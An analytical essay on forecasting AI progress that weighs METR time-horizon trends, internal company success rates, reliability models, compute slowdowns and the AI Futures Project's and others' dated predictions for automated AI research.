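In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses these figures to estimate agents' 80% horizon, the length of the longest tasks they complete at least 80% of the time. He puts it at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. His benchmark-based estimates, which he gets from the ECI by counting about five points as one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. By his count, the original *AI 2027* scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100.

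Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes break. If 10% of tasks were impossible, an agent that could do 80% of the others would have a recorded success rate of only 72%. Its true 80% horizon would then be the task length at which the recorded rate is 72%, which is longer than the length at which the recorded rate is 80%. Naam says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

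Part of the gap comes from whose working time is being estimated. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam acknowledges that someone who works in that exact field may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time its own researchers would need. If the full factor of ten applied, the gaps would shrink from 33 and 41 times to about three and four. Naam is right that a gap remains, but it could be much smaller than his headline figures.

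He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. OpenAI's two pairs of figures allow a rough check. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges of task length (on a logarithmic scale), and draw METR's S-shaped curve through the two success rates for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
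|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is a little slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon grows by only about 30%. In this calculation, agents became much better at tasks they used to fail, but they still failed many short ones. This supports Naam's claim about the 80% horizon and shows how much the measured growth depends on choosing 80% instead of 50%.

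The calculation is sensitive to small changes in the data, though. If the success rate on the longer tasks in March was 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon was under six minutes that month and nearly tripled by October, while the 50% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, exactly METR's rate. The 80% figures also lie far outside the two ranges used here, and OpenAI's data for shorter tasks would give much better estimates of them.

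A more serious problem is that researchers change what they ask agents to do. OpenAI reports that they increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, and it warns in its November figures that the mix may affect the success rates. In a made-up example, agents improve from 60% to 80% on simple tasks and from 10% to 30% on difficult ones of the same length. If the share of difficult tasks rises from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate is

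before: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%,

after: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%.

The agents have become much better at both, but the company's data shows no progress. Sorting tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes only part of this effect, so Naam's slow trend could partly reflect researchers' growing trust in the agents. This objection applies less to the level of performance than to the trend, since these are tasks that people in an AI company want done.

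In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania responds to a critic who cited METR's time horizons and the ECI as evidence for very short timelines. He accepts Naam's chart as a sign that graphs of exponential progress can mislead. Company data is a better guide than a benchmark to how useful agents are today, but it can't by itself support a long timeline, because the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks almost tripled in seven months.

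### Reliability over many steps

Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate, so a rise from 90% to 99% reliability per step makes a large difference. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of getting through n steps is p^n. Solving for n gives the number of steps an agent can manage at a given overall success rate:

| Success per step | Steps at 50% overall | Steps at 80% overall |
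|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten, an agent can complete tasks ten times as long. A steady fall in errors can therefore make time horizons grow exponentially, even if the agent learns nothing specific to long tasks. Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes, so errors can matter less than the table suggests.

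Ord turned this idea into a simple model in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 0.5^(t / T₅₀),

where t is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. An 80% success rate requires t / T₅₀ = log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.32, so the 80% horizon should always be about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99% reliability the task would have to be 69 times shorter than at 50%.

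METR's measurements on its original suite allow a test of the 0.32. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 from Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*:

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
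| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

The model overestimates the 80% horizon for all three, and for Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of more than three. METR's estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. But under the model, even the bottom of that interval would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. 80,000 Hours gives September 2026 figures of more than 16 hours at 50% and about three hours at 80%, which also put the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon below 0.19.

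A likely reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an agent. Suppose the agent is 20 times more likely to fail in any given minute on half of all tasks than on the other half. Even if each half follows Ord's rule exactly, the 80% horizon for all the tasks together is only 0.21 times the 50% horizon. The harder half causes failures even on short tasks, while the easier half keeps the success rate up on long ones. This fits METR's results for GPT-5, which always succeeded on some tasks near its 50% horizon and always failed on others.

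So a 50% horizon can grow quickly while the agent keeps failing on certain kinds of short tasks. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled, but the 80% horizon grew by only a third. Any forecast that uses a fixed ratio to convert the 50% horizon into higher-reliability horizons will probably put reliable agents too early.

Failures that always happen on the same tasks are easier to work around than random ones, since users can learn what not to delegate. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task succeeds three times in a row only 34% of the time. One that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest succeeds three times in a row on 70% of all tasks. ShellBench measures this consistency by running each task three times under the same conditions. Its everyday tasks involve emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and attempted fraud. GPT-6 Astra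 did best but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which cites TechCrunch.

In many of these failures, the agent didn't notice something. Agents didn't account for a child's school pickup in 79.5% of cases, and they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%. The software around the model also mattered. One of Meta's models scored 56% in one agent program and 38% in another, which suggests that better software could remove some of these failures without further training.

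Even higher levels of reliability are hard to measure. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The tasks would also need to be almost free of errors, because if 2% of them were broken, no agent could score more than 98%.

### How well the rate is known

On checkable tasks, forecasters know the rate of improvement fairly well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The estimates of the horizons were less certain. Including the attempts in which people failed raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

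ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and the true horizons grew faster than METR reported. The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. When METR (2026) updated its suite in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in that suite, and the rest relied on estimates.

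Strong evidence shows that models are improving at open-ended work. Professionals preferred the model's work or liked it equally far more often in 2026 than in 2025, and OpenAI's agents finished more of the tasks that researchers gave them. 80,000 Hours describes harder-to-verify work as improving rapidly from a lower base, and the measurements clearly support both parts of that description. The generation of systems that can complete a week of well-specified work half the time passes 12% of GDPx and does not design any evaluations that METR's staff would use.

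The claim that progress is rapid is less secure. The 2025 comparison found a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, but even the messier ones were fairly tidy. GDPval also shows fast progress, but its tasks come with complete instructions. OpenAI's figures are compatible with METR's pace at 50% success and with a much slower one at 80%. GDPx, METR's judgement tasks and Google's chart each cover a single date, so they can't be used to measure a rate. Repeating METR's evaluation-design task, with the same staff scoring new models' proposals alongside some written by people, would be more informative than another doubling on tasks that a program can score.

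## From capability trends to a date

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose a milestone, a starting point and a rate of progress. Take software tasks that would keep a person busy for a working month, about 167 hours, and suppose the milestone is an 80% success rate on tasks of that length. If the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait is

wait = doubling time × log₂(167 hours / current horizon).

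In May 2026, METR's longest 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 5.8 doublings. A forecaster who distrusts benchmarks could instead start from 16 minutes, Naam's estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* for real work inside OpenAI in October, which leaves 9.3 doublings. The table gives the resulting dates for doubling times of four months, roughly the recent pace, and seven months, METR's original estimate.

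| Starting point | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 h 6 min in May 2026 | spring 2028 | autumn 2029 |
| 16 min in October 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |

Small errors in the starting point barely matter. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, which brings the first date forward by only six weeks. The gap between benchmarks and real work matters much more, and its size is in dispute. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), thought that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. At the faster rate, that would add four to six months to the benchmark date, instead of a year and a half. (His factor probably refers to 50% success, where the gap may be smaller.)

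A constant doubling time is also an assumption. Greenblatt argues that an agent able to notice and repair its own mistakes could in principle keep working indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling should be easier than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait starting at 3 hours 6 minutes falls from 23 months to 18, and the wait starting at 16 minutes falls from 37 months to 25. Under the same rule, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. That result is not meant literally, but it illustrates how much a modest change in the assumption can move the answer.

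A model that could do month-long tasks would also not be AGI. At this milestone it would still fail one task in five, and METR's tasks come with instructions and tests that most jobs lack. In August 2025, Greenblatt guessed that AI would need about two more years to get from month-long benchmark tasks at 80% to fully automating research engineering, then another three months to a year and a half to automate the rest of AI research. Adding those guesses to spring 2028 puts full automation of AI research between mid-2030 and autumn 2031, though he expected shorter gaps if AI reached the month-long milestone early.

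### If compute grows more slowly

The rate of doubling may also depend on the supply of chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would follow if it does. (Joel Becker works at METR.) In outline, they reason like this:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute and on the quality of its algorithms.
2. Investment in compute also leads to better algorithms.
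3. From 2019 to 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates.
4. The growth rate of the horizon must therefore be proportional to the growth rate of compute.

A simple formula shows why. Let H be the horizon, C the compute and A the quality of the algorithms, with

log H = a × log C + b × log A.

If A grows as a power of compute, so that log A = s × log C, then log H = (a + b × s) × log C. When log C grows half as fast, so does log H, and the horizon takes twice as long to double.

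Whitfill and his co-authors applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its own compute. In the result, AI can complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. They describe their experimental evidence for the theory as limited.

A slowdown in compute growth can easily produce a delay of seven years. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year until the end of 2028 and then by a factor of 1.56 a year, the rate Todd thinks possible if lithography machines become the limit. A four-month doubling time would then lengthen to 12.5 months, and a seven-month one to 22 months.

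| Starting point | Doubling time until 2029 | Date without a slowdown | Date with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 h 6 min | 4 months | spring 2028 | spring 2028 |
| 3 h 6 min | 7 months | autumn 2029 | early 2031 |
| 16 min | 4 months | late 2029 | autumn 2031 |
| 16 min | 7 months | early 2032 | late 2038 |

In the first row, AI reaches the milestone before the slowdown starts, so the date doesn't change. In the last row, most of the doublings are still to come in 2029, so the date is almost seven years later. The supply of chips therefore matters far more to forecasts of late AGI than to forecasts of AGI in 2027 or 2028. This is also why Todd's probabilities include a fast scenario and a much slower one, with rather little in between.

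The calculation leaves out AI that improves AI. Whitfill and his co-authors say their model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers keep making better algorithms without more chips. METR's assessment of Anthropic is some evidence against the strict proportion, since the company's models improved faster without a speed-up in training compute. But the theory is about compute investment more broadly, and Anthropic's spending on experiments may have grown faster than its spending on training runs.

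### How the AI Futures Project gets a date

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, includes this feedback in its forecasts. Its model has several milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is one that the company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group treats TED-AI as AGI, which sets a higher bar than matching skilled people.

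As Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe it, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. They put AI progress on a scale of effective compute. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of ECI points.
2. They estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires, using time horizons, coding speed-up or company revenue as a guide.
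3. They simulate the growth of compute, the research workforce and the work done by AI. As AI does more of the research, effective compute grows faster.
4. Once AI can do all the coding, progress depends mainly on "research taste", the ability to choose good ideas and experiments. The simulation continues until AI reaches the later milestones.
5. They repeat this with many different values for the uncertain quantities, which gives a probability for each date. Each forecaster then adjusts the result by hand.

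The original version used only time horizons in the second step. The authors now consider this a serious weakness, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer to use coding speed-up, or "uplift". If programmers work twice as fast with AI, uplift is 2 and the gain, which is uplift minus 1, is 1. They assume that the gain, not uplift itself, grows exponentially.

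Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2 now, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date in spring 2028. The evidence for his starting value is very uneven. One METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. The simple version of the calculation is quite sensitive to that range:

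| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 5 months | autumn 2027 |
| 2× | 3.5 months | late 2027 |
| 2× | 5 months | spring 2028 |
| 1.2× | 5 months | spring 2029 |
| 1.04× | 5 months | spring 2030 |

Estimates based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is only weak evidence, because the same three people chose the values for every estimate. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have leaned towards values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Brendan Halstead thought the results implied too much certainty and lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data.

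In February 2026, METR published a much simpler model by Thomas Kwa that keeps the basic idea but uses only eight parameters. It gives a later-sounding date, around 2032, for the automation of 99% of AI research and development.

### Four revisions in a year

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, in large part because the group expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August. The group estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

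The November revision was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* within days of METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they call the biggest source of the change. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been around 2030, according to the blogger Zvi.

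They extrapolated in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of self-improving software by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
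| Keep only the full model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The last row needs particular care. Lifland and his co-authors convert METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, which is about the normal rate of progress plus 80% of the extra progress (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

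When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, something unlikely may have happened, the observation may be wrong, or the model may be wrong. Keeping only the simulations that match the observation assumes the first explanation. The authors also looked for flaws in the model but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

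The observation is uncertain too. METR said a total speed-up of 1.3, the bottom of its range, would not surprise it. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be a factor of 1.24, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt, according to Zvi, had already expected this year. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Zvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

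### Greenblatt's two updates

In August 2025, GPT-5's 50% horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt had thought more reinforcement learning and bigger training runs might bring a horizon of eight hours. In response, he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He now expected horizons to double every 170 days, which put month-long tasks at 80% reliability about four years away. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance.

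It may seem odd to become less optimistic in a year of above-average progress. But a forecast should respond to the difference between what happened and what the forecaster expected. Imagine someone who thinks there are two possible worlds. In the fast one, AI research has a 50% chance of being fully automatic by 2029, and in the steady one it has 10%. If the forecaster gives the fast world a probability of 37.5%, the overall chance is

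0.375 × 50% + 0.625 × 10% = 25%.

Now the best model reaches two hours instead of eight. If that result is about four times as likely in the steady world, the probability of the fast world falls to 12.5%, and the overall chance falls to

0.125 × 50% + 0.875 × 10% = 15%.

The best score has gone up and the date has still moved later. (The two worlds are invented, but the totals match Greenblatt's.)

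In early 2026 he reversed the update. He raised his estimate for full automation by the end of 2028 to a little below 30%, or about 26% on his strictest definition. The new models had twice exceeded his expectations, and he expected a large increase in training compute that year, probably mostly for pretraining. He had also seen agents do very large software tasks when they could easily test their own work. He gave agents two projects that would take people 3 to 30 years in total. The agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code quality was low.

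Greenblatt had expected the 50% horizon on such easily tested tasks to be about four times longer than on METR's collection, but he now thought it was about 20 times longer. He had misjudged how uneven the abilities were as much as how fast they grew. On a difficult AI research task, the agents made a few days' to a bit over a week's progress, and mostly lacked good ideas about what to try. Redwood Research reports that he thought judgement was improving much more slowly than general agent skills. His 2025 forecast had therefore underestimated how much reinforcement learning and better scaffolding could do on checkable work, but his doubts about the rest of the job mostly held up.

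His forecasts, like the earlier calculation from month-long tasks, show that adding up stages can mislead. His median for AI research reaching "parity", the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020, was early 2031. His median for TED-AI was about three and a half years later, even though he expects a typical gap of only about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. Every stage has a small chance of taking very long, which pushes the median for the final milestone later than the typical gap alone would.

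### Forecasts with different milestones

Forecasters outside this group mostly give later dates, but they are forecasting different things. The table includes AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers; the Forecasting Research Institute, which questions a standing panel of experts; and Metaculus, a website where anyone can make a forecast.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
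|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None |
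| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | about one in three within a year | Development does not slow |

The conditions attached to a forecast change what its date means. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is about 40%. The institute's superforecasters, who have an excellent record on other questions, gave a median date of 2047, assuming that the panel reaches this agreement before 2100.

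The wording of the question matters just as much. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for every task, although an occupation is a bundle of tasks and the two dates should be close. Metaculus's question requires a robot that can assemble a model car, which Christiano's milestone doesn't specify. Metaculus gave August 2028 for an easier milestone that it calls "weakly general AI".

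Christiano's forecast stands out because his milestone is higher than AGI and his date is earlier than almost anyone's. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, records him saying that there is a reasonable chance of AI "much better than humans at almost everything" within a year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month helped to change his mind. (The 10% in the headline is the chance of AI taking control from humans, which is a separate question.)

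Christiano asks what would happen if machine learning research went the way of mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argues that machine learning shares many features with mathematics and attracts far more investment, although it is messier and its experiments need more compute. His argument relies on an analogy, and a proof has a clearer test of success than most experiments do. Christiano says no quantitative model or comparable past event can put a number on the takeover risk, so any figure is someone's subjective opinion. The same surely applies to his one-in-three estimate.

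Some of the disagreement is due to timing, because the institute surveyed its panel before GPT-6 Astra, the October results in mathematics and METR's assessment. The institute has said that recent benchmark scores suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But half a year of news can't explain a gap of more than twenty years. Forecasters differ mainly on whether AI research will soon be automated, and whether that would then quickly solve the remaining problems. Erdil saw the same evidence in November as Kokotajlo did, and kept a median of 2040 for full automation.

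Forecasts can also move later for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later in December 2025 largely because its model had changed, while benchmark scores kept rising. Anyone comparing headline dates from two editions of a forecast should first check whether the milestone, the condition or the method changed.

### Pauses and conditional dates

Since August, the AI Futures Project has said explicitly that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. It had previously been unclear about this, and some of its forecasters had allowed for political delays while others had not. The difference became important in 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President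 Trump disagreed.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and that there is a 40% chance of a pause long enough to prevent it that year. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 50% = 30%. The 20-point drop reflects what governments and companies might do. It is not evidence that reinforcement learning has run into diminishing returns or that the skills it produces fail to carry over to other work.

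The effect of a pause also depends on what developers stop doing. Christiano wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Constantin reports that he expects this to take at least months, possibly six to twelve. This pause would hold back the part of effective compute growth that comes from better algorithms, while chip factories and data centres kept growing. Developers could then resume with much more compute and might make up part of the lost time. A limit on large training runs, by contrast, would leave researchers free to improve their methods in small experiments.

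If developers do slow down, a missed date in 2027 will be weak evidence against the trends behind the forecast. Forecasters would have to look at narrower evidence, such as how much a model gained from each tenfold increase in compute before the pause, or how quickly agents improved at research while developers were still training them at full speed. A forecast can also help make its own date wrong. The post in which Lifland and his co-authors predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 called for an industry-wide pause, which would delay that milestone if companies followed the advice.
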